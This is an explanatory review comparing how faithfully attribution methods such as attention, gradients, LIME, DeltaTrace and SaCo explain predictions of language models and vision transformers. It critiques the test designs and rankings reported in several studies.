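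When a question is about one specific change, it's usually better to make that change and run the model again. Testing the effect of removing one word from a film review, for example, takes only one run. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing, although it requires many more runs when many features can change together. In their example, reliably detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs.

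## Which family is more faithful in direct comparisons

A direct comparison scores several attribution methods with the same test, on the same model and inputs. In early comparisons on text classifiers, gradients and LIME scored higher than attention. In newer tests on language models, attention often scores higher than gradients, but the ranking can change with the task, the prompt's wording or how the test removes text.

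### Early comparisons on text classifiers

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) compared several groups of techniques on three tasks and three model architectures. The main finding, according to Atanasova's thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), was that gradient-based methods performed best across tasks and architectures.

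That finding covers more than faithfulness, since the study also measured, among other properties, how well the explanations indicated the model's confidence and how far they agreed with the words people had marked. A method could therefore come first overall without being the most faithful. The gradient-based methods also include both signed and unsigned scores, because the study reduced each word's gradient to one number both by its mean, which can be negative, and by its L2 norm, which can't.

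Other experiments from this period gave less consistent results. On film reviews in the ERASER benchmark, LIME was the most faithful, followed by gradients and then attention. In the Recursive ROAR experiments, which involved retraining the model after each round of masking, the ranking depended on the model and the task.

### Attention and gradients in seven language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared attention with gradients in seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. They averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed the rest and measured how much of the prediction survived:

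retention = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text)),

where s is the model's score for its original answer. If the score is 0.78 for the full text, 0.72 for the kept tokens and 0.50 for an empty text, the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79%.

They then repeated the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative method should get about 50%. This control is useful because random sets also produce unnatural text. If any fragment of the text would preserve the prediction, the random sets preserve it too, and the explanation has no advantage over them.

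Averaged over the seven models, the win rates when the test deleted the other tokens were:

| Dataset | Task | Attention | Gradient | Models in which attention led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of short film reviews | 57.2% | 47.1% | 7 of 7 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of long film reviews | 68.8% | 64.7% | 6 of 7 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 73.5% | 59.4% | 6 of 7 |
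| AG News | Topic of a news item | 56.4% | 48.5% | 6 of 7 |

Attention did better in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The paper's advice to use gradients for topic classification doesn't fit these figures, because attention did better on AG News in every model except Mistral.

Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation "anti-faithful" if its win rate is below 50%. With deletion, this happened in 18 of 56 settings, 14 with gradients and four with attention. But half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that the paper reports for other settings extend about 2 to 5 points either way. Only two were below 40%, both with gradients. The claim "worse than random in nearly one-third of settings" is therefore too strong, although gradients clearly did poorly on short texts.

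A method that picks tokens at random can also win less than 50% of comparisons on very short texts, because a tie counts as a loss. In a text of five tokens, the top 20% is a single token, and a random draw matches the method's token one time in five. The method would then win about 40% of the comparisons. In a text of 20 tokens, this effect is negligible.

A larger problem is that the paper doesn't define its gradient score or state whether the score is signed. In the review "The acting is superb but the plot is dull", a ranking by gradient size could keep both "superb" and "dull", which would preserve a favourable verdict less well than keeping "superb" and a neutral word. A signed ranking would leave out "dull". The results therefore count against whichever gradient score the experiment used, but they don't show that gradients in general are less faithful than attention.

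### How removal and prompts change the order

Basu and Chakraborty also ran the test with infill, which replaces the removed tokens with passages from other texts in the dataset. For attention in Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with infill. For gradients, it hardly changed, going from 83.7% to 83.4%. Attention therefore scored slightly higher than gradients with deletion but much lower with infill.

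The test is harder with infill than with deletion. Suppose the sentences are "A man is asleep on a bench" and "The man is awake", and the explanation selects "asleep" and "awake". After deletion, the model's input contains little besides this contradiction. Infill surrounds the same two words with words about dogs, markets or football, so the model has to detect the contradiction among other possible relations. An explanation could therefore pass with deletion and fail with infill even if it is right about the original text.

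The drop in Llama 3.2 is an extreme case. Across the three datasets with short texts, the median gap for attention was only 1.7 percentage points. On the long IMDb reviews, infill raised attention's win rate in four of the seven models, including Llama 3.2, where it rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review severely damages the input, whereas infill preserves its length.

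The wording of the prompt also affected the comparison. For GPT-2 on SST-2, attention led gradients by 10.7 points with one prompt and trailed by 11.8 with a shorter one. On e-SNLI, attention ranged from 71.5 points ahead to 2.7 behind. GPT-2 answered only 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among three answers. The e-SNLI results are therefore weak evidence about models that can do the task, although an explanation can be faithful to a model that guesses.

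The ranking also differed by language. In Mistral, attention had a win rate of 72.6% on Arabic tweets, compared with 39.9% for gradients. On Turkish texts, gradients had the higher win rate, at 71.5% to attention's 57.2%.

### Adding perturbation methods

The main ICE experiment doesn't include a perturbation method, but a smaller one on BERT does. It used a sufficiency score, with higher values for explanations whose selected words preserve more of the prediction:

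| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 | 0.182 | 0.450 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.492 | 0.149 | 0.406 |
| Attention | 0.398 | 0.385 | 0.352 |
| Gradient | 0.394 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LIME came first on both datasets with short texts but was far behind gradients and attention on the long reviews. This may be because LIME estimates a coefficient for each word from a limited number of random samples, so its estimates become noisier as the text gets longer.

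The paper also gives the share of texts on which each method beat random sets by a statistically significant margin. On SST-2, that share was 11.4% for LIME and 0% for the other three methods, but these zeros may be misleading. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple tests covered all 500 texts at the paper's threshold of 0.10, no text could count as significant unless at least 50 reached that minimum. A method that clearly beat random sets on 9% of the texts would then get 0%.

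Huang and Chan compared all three families in larger models, using attention from the last layer only. Besides the tests with random masking, they ran a standard deletion test, which removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the model's answer flips. Higher values are better:

| Model and dataset | Attention | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients | Value Zeroing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
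| Llama 3.1 8B, IMDb | 0.257 | 0.193 | 0.169 | 0.262 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SST-2 | 0.331 | 0.306 | 0.282 | 0.346 | 0.287 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.249 | 0.229 |
| Mistral 7B, IMDb | 0.272 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.242 | 0.189 |
| Mistral 7B, SST-2 | 0.355 | 0.284 | 0.301 | 0.349 | 0.290 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.281 | 0.258 | 0.234 |

Attention beat every gradient method on both sentiment datasets, which agrees with ICE. On BoolQ, where the model answers a yes/no question about a passage, every gradient method beat attention. Value Zeroing, the perturbation method, did about as well as attention on all three datasets, but it took 45 seconds per IMDb review on Llama, compared with 0.3 seconds for attention and 0.6 for gradient×input.

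In the deletion test, integrated gradients did worse than random scores on IMDb in both models. In the insertion test, which starts from an empty text and adds the highest-scoring tokens first, every gradient method beat random scores on every dataset. The difference could arise because a long review usually contains many sentiment words. A method that finds a few of them can quickly restore the right answer by insertion, but it has to find nearly all of them to flip the answer by deletion.

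### Long prompts and reasoning

Sentiment tests explain one label for one text. Liang and colleagues instead compared seven methods on whole responses from Qwen3-8B, including the model's reasoning, across 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. Their main measure, RISE, is the area under a deletion curve, so lower is better. These are the results for five of the tasks:

| Task | DeltaTrace | FlashTrace | Information flow routes | AttnLRP | Perturbation |
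|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.232 | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Combining several facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.070 | 0.128 | 0.146 | 0.286 | 0.249 |
| Following ten variable assignments | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.153 | 0.357 | 0.466 |
| Retrieving values for two keys (MQ-Q2) | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.196 | 0.095 |
| Retrieving values for eight keys (MQ-Q8) | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.371 | 0.377 | 0.499 |

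FlashTrace traces a response back to its sources in the text in repeated steps. The information flow routes method traces how tokens contribute to the model's hidden vectors, without counting changes in the attention weights. The perturbation method masks parts of the input separately.

DeltaTrace had the lowest (best) score on 10 of the 13 tasks. It did worse than FlashTrace on all three tasks with several keys, and with eight keys it ranked fourth. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on nine tasks and again did worse on all three with several keys.

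Liang and colleagues developed DeltaTrace and also ran this comparison, whose design favors their method in some ways. The test replaces masked tokens with the end-of-sequence token, which DeltaTrace also uses as its reference. The two ends of the deletion curve are therefore the same two runs whose difference DeltaTrace divides among the tokens. Methods with other baselines are scored on the effects of a replacement they don't use.

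DeltaTrace also ranks tokens by signed score in this test, but it is hard to tell how much that helps. The test rescales the curve to run from 1 for the full prompt to 0 for the fully masked one, sets values outside that range to the nearest limit, and prevents the curve from rising. In the additive model with contributions of +3, +1 and −2, ranking by signed score and ranking by size both give a curve of 1, 0, 0, 0, so the sign makes no difference. With contributions of −3, +2 and +2, however, ranking by signed score gives 1, 0, 0, 0 and ranking by size gives 1, 1, 1, 0.

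DeltaTrace's lead doesn't seem to depend on its negative scores. Liang and colleagues set those scores to zero for a second measure, which also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the drop in the output, and DeltaTrace still came first on 11 of the 13 tasks.

The benchmark includes neither raw attention nor plain gradients, so it can't show which of those is more faithful. AttnLRP, which works backwards from the output, beat the perturbation method on seven tasks and lost on six. Information flow routes beat both on all 13. The perturbation method's losses are surprising because the test itself masks tokens. However, masking tokens separately misses redundant evidence. The response is also fixed during the test, so once the reasoning contains "x = 5", the model can copy the 5 from there even if the original assignment is gone from the prompt.

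### Planted evidence

In most comparisons, nobody knows in advance which words the model used. Researchers can get closer to a known answer by adding a meaningless word to some training reviews and labelling all of those reviews favourable. If the trained model gives a favourable verdict whenever the word appears, and changes it when the word is removed, a faithful method should give the word a high score. This test works only if the researchers check that the model learned the shortcut, and a method that finds one obvious word may still miss evidence spread over a whole text.

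Some of the retrieval tasks in the DeltaTrace benchmark offer a similar check. They hide sentences that pair a key with a number in a long text, then ask for the number. The model could hardly give the right number without reading the corresponding sentence, so here the marked evidence says more about faithfulness than human labels usually do. The measure is the share of the planted tokens that a method includes in its top 10%:

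| Method | Two keys | Two values for one key | Eight keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaTrace | 67.2% | 77.8% | 13.6% |
| Information flow routes | 47.1% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| FlashTrace | 46.3% | 53.5% | 7.7% |
| Perturbation | 39.1% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| AttnLRP | 21.5% | 25.4% | 7.6% |

With eight keys, every method in the table except DeltaTrace found fewer of the planted tokens than a random choice would, which is about 10%. DeltaTrace found the most planted evidence but got a worse deletion score than three of the other methods, so the best method depends on the test, even on the same prompts. Finding the planted evidence also doesn't show that DeltaTrace's signs are right, because this measure uses only its positive scores.

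### Vision transformers

A common reference method for vision transformers is Chefer and colleagues' 2021 rule, which multiplies attention by its gradient in every layer and keeps the positive products. Šula (2026) notes in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* that Chefer's group found the rule at least as good as their earlier method, which needed relevance propagation through the whole network.

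These comparisons usually remove image patches in order of their scores. Wu and colleagues object that the least important 10% of patches are then removed only after the other 90%, so the test can't measure their separate effect. Their alternative, SaCo, divides the patches into groups by score and removes each group separately from the complete image. For every pair of groups, it checks whether the one with the higher score has at least as large an effect. SaCo adds the difference between the two scores if it does and subtracts it if not, then divides the result by the sum of all the differences.

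Suppose three groups have scores of 5, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the model's confidence by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05. SaCo weights each pair of groups by the difference between their scores. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so that pair counts −2. The other two pairs are in the right order and count +4 and +2. The sum is 4 and the weights total 8, so SaCo is 4/8, or 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. According to Šula, SaCo correlates at only 0.18 to 0.22 with the usual removal measures, which correlate with one another at 0.48 on average. A method that leads on one measure may therefore do poorly on another.

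Šula tried to improve on Chefer and colleagues' rule using sparse autoencoders. In selected layers, the method multiplies the attention to each patch by a factor that depends on how active the autoencoder's features are and how strongly they affect the target logit. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs, this raised SaCo by 10.5% to 34.8% and another correlation measure by 9.7% to 43.0%. Scores on an ordinary removal test improved less, by 1.8% to 10.8%. These gains are relative, so a rise in SaCo from 0.20 to 0.27 would count as 35%.

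Šula attributes the gains to the meaningful concepts that the features represent, but the algebra suggests a simpler explanation. If g is the gradient for a patch's hidden vector x, f the feature activations and D the matrix that turns features back into a hidden vector, the score for the patch is

s = Σₖ (Dᵀg)ₖ fₖ = g · Df ≈ g · x.

Adding up the features gives almost exactly gradient×input for the hidden vector, differing only by the autoencoder's constant term and reconstruction error. The autoencoders for the medical images reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the hidden vectors, so the error should usually be small. The improvement may therefore come from adding gradient×input to Chefer and colleagues' rule, regardless of what the features mean.

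The thesis includes a control that shuffles the columns of D. But shuffling also destroys the relation Df ≈ x, so worse results wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. Gradient×input on the original hidden vector would be a better control. The factors are always positive (between 0.1 and 10 in the main setting), so the final heat map still can't show evidence against a class.

### Why the rankings differ

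Taking attention from the last layer may explain why it did well on sentiment but poorly on BoolQ. By that layer, the position that produces the answer can attend to a position where earlier layers have gathered the relevant facts. Last-layer attention then points to that position instead of the words the facts came from, while gradients follow the computation back to the input words. This would matter more for a question about a passage than for a review in which single words carry much of the sentiment. Averaging attention over all layers, as in ICE, should reduce the problem.

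Greater depth doesn't consistently favour gradients, however. Huang and Chan also tested the much deeper 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Attention had an average sufficiency score of 0.619 on this model, compared with 0.590 to 0.603 for the gradient methods, and also scored better on comprehensiveness. It had no such consistent lead on the smaller models. The result comes from a single large model run with compressed weights, but it fits Liu and colleagues' finding that adding layers made the signs of most attribution methods, including gradients, less reliable.

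Text length matters too, but its effect differs between studies. In ICE, the gap between attention and gradients was smaller on long IMDb reviews than on short SST-2 ones. In Huang and Chan's deletion test on Llama, attention's lead over gradient×input was larger on IMDb. The two studies used different attention scores, and ICE keeps the top words while the deletion test removes them.

How a study turns a gradient into a score can matter as much as the choice between families. In the tests on specially trained masked models, keeping the signs helped integrated gradients a lot on short film reviews but made gradient×input worse than random. A comparison that lists a single result for "gradient" could therefore show a high or low one depending on a choice that some papers don't report.

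Replacing words instead of deleting them can also reverse the ranking of the methods. Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on 100 short reviews and found win rates of 59.8% for attention and 52.8% for gradients when they deleted words. When they replaced the words with an "unknown" token, the rates fell to 12.9% and 22.0%. They consider the model's output on such texts degenerate, which is a good reason to ignore the reversed ranking. However, many studies use mask tokens without a random control that would reveal this problem.

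Huang and Chan's sufficiency test also favours gradients when it holds the attention weights fixed, which means methods get no credit for identifying words that redirect attention. In this version, at least three of the four gradient methods beat attention on average in both smaller models.

Finally, the methods may explain different targets, such as the answer alone or the whole response, including the reasoning before the answer. In the DeltaTrace benchmark, AttnLRP recovered 79% of the relevant variable assignments on average when it explained only the answer, about as much as information flow routes. When it explained the whole response, its deletion scores on the same tasks were about two to three times those of information flow routes (lower is better).

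### Position and word bias

A method can also favour certain positions or words regardless of what the model used. Basu and Chakraborty present four short favourable reviews in which gradients for Llama 3.1 selected "a" (in three reviews) or "uses" (in the fourth) rather than words such as "gorgeous" and "heartfelt". The selected words did worse than every random set in both the deletion and infill tests.

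Basu and Chakraborty describe these choices as function words at the start of the sentence. "Uses" isn't a function word, which suggests position may matter more than word type. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with integrated gradients, which gave the first token the highest score in more than a third of one model's responses. Moving the same word to different positions, and putting different words first, would separate the bias toward position from the bias toward word type.

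The four reviews are weaker support for the test itself. The paper uses them as cases with a known outcome, in which deletion and infill should both give a low win rate. But the only independent reason to expect a low win rate is that "a" looks like a poor explanation, which is a judgement about plausibility. On e-SNLI, the same paper found almost no correlation between agreement with human explanations and the win rate.

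Comparing a biased method with random word sets can show that it does badly, but can't reveal the bias when it happens to help. If reviews often open with their verdict, a method that always marks the first few words will beat random sets without using any information about the model. Comparing each method with a rule that always selects the opening words would expose this bias.
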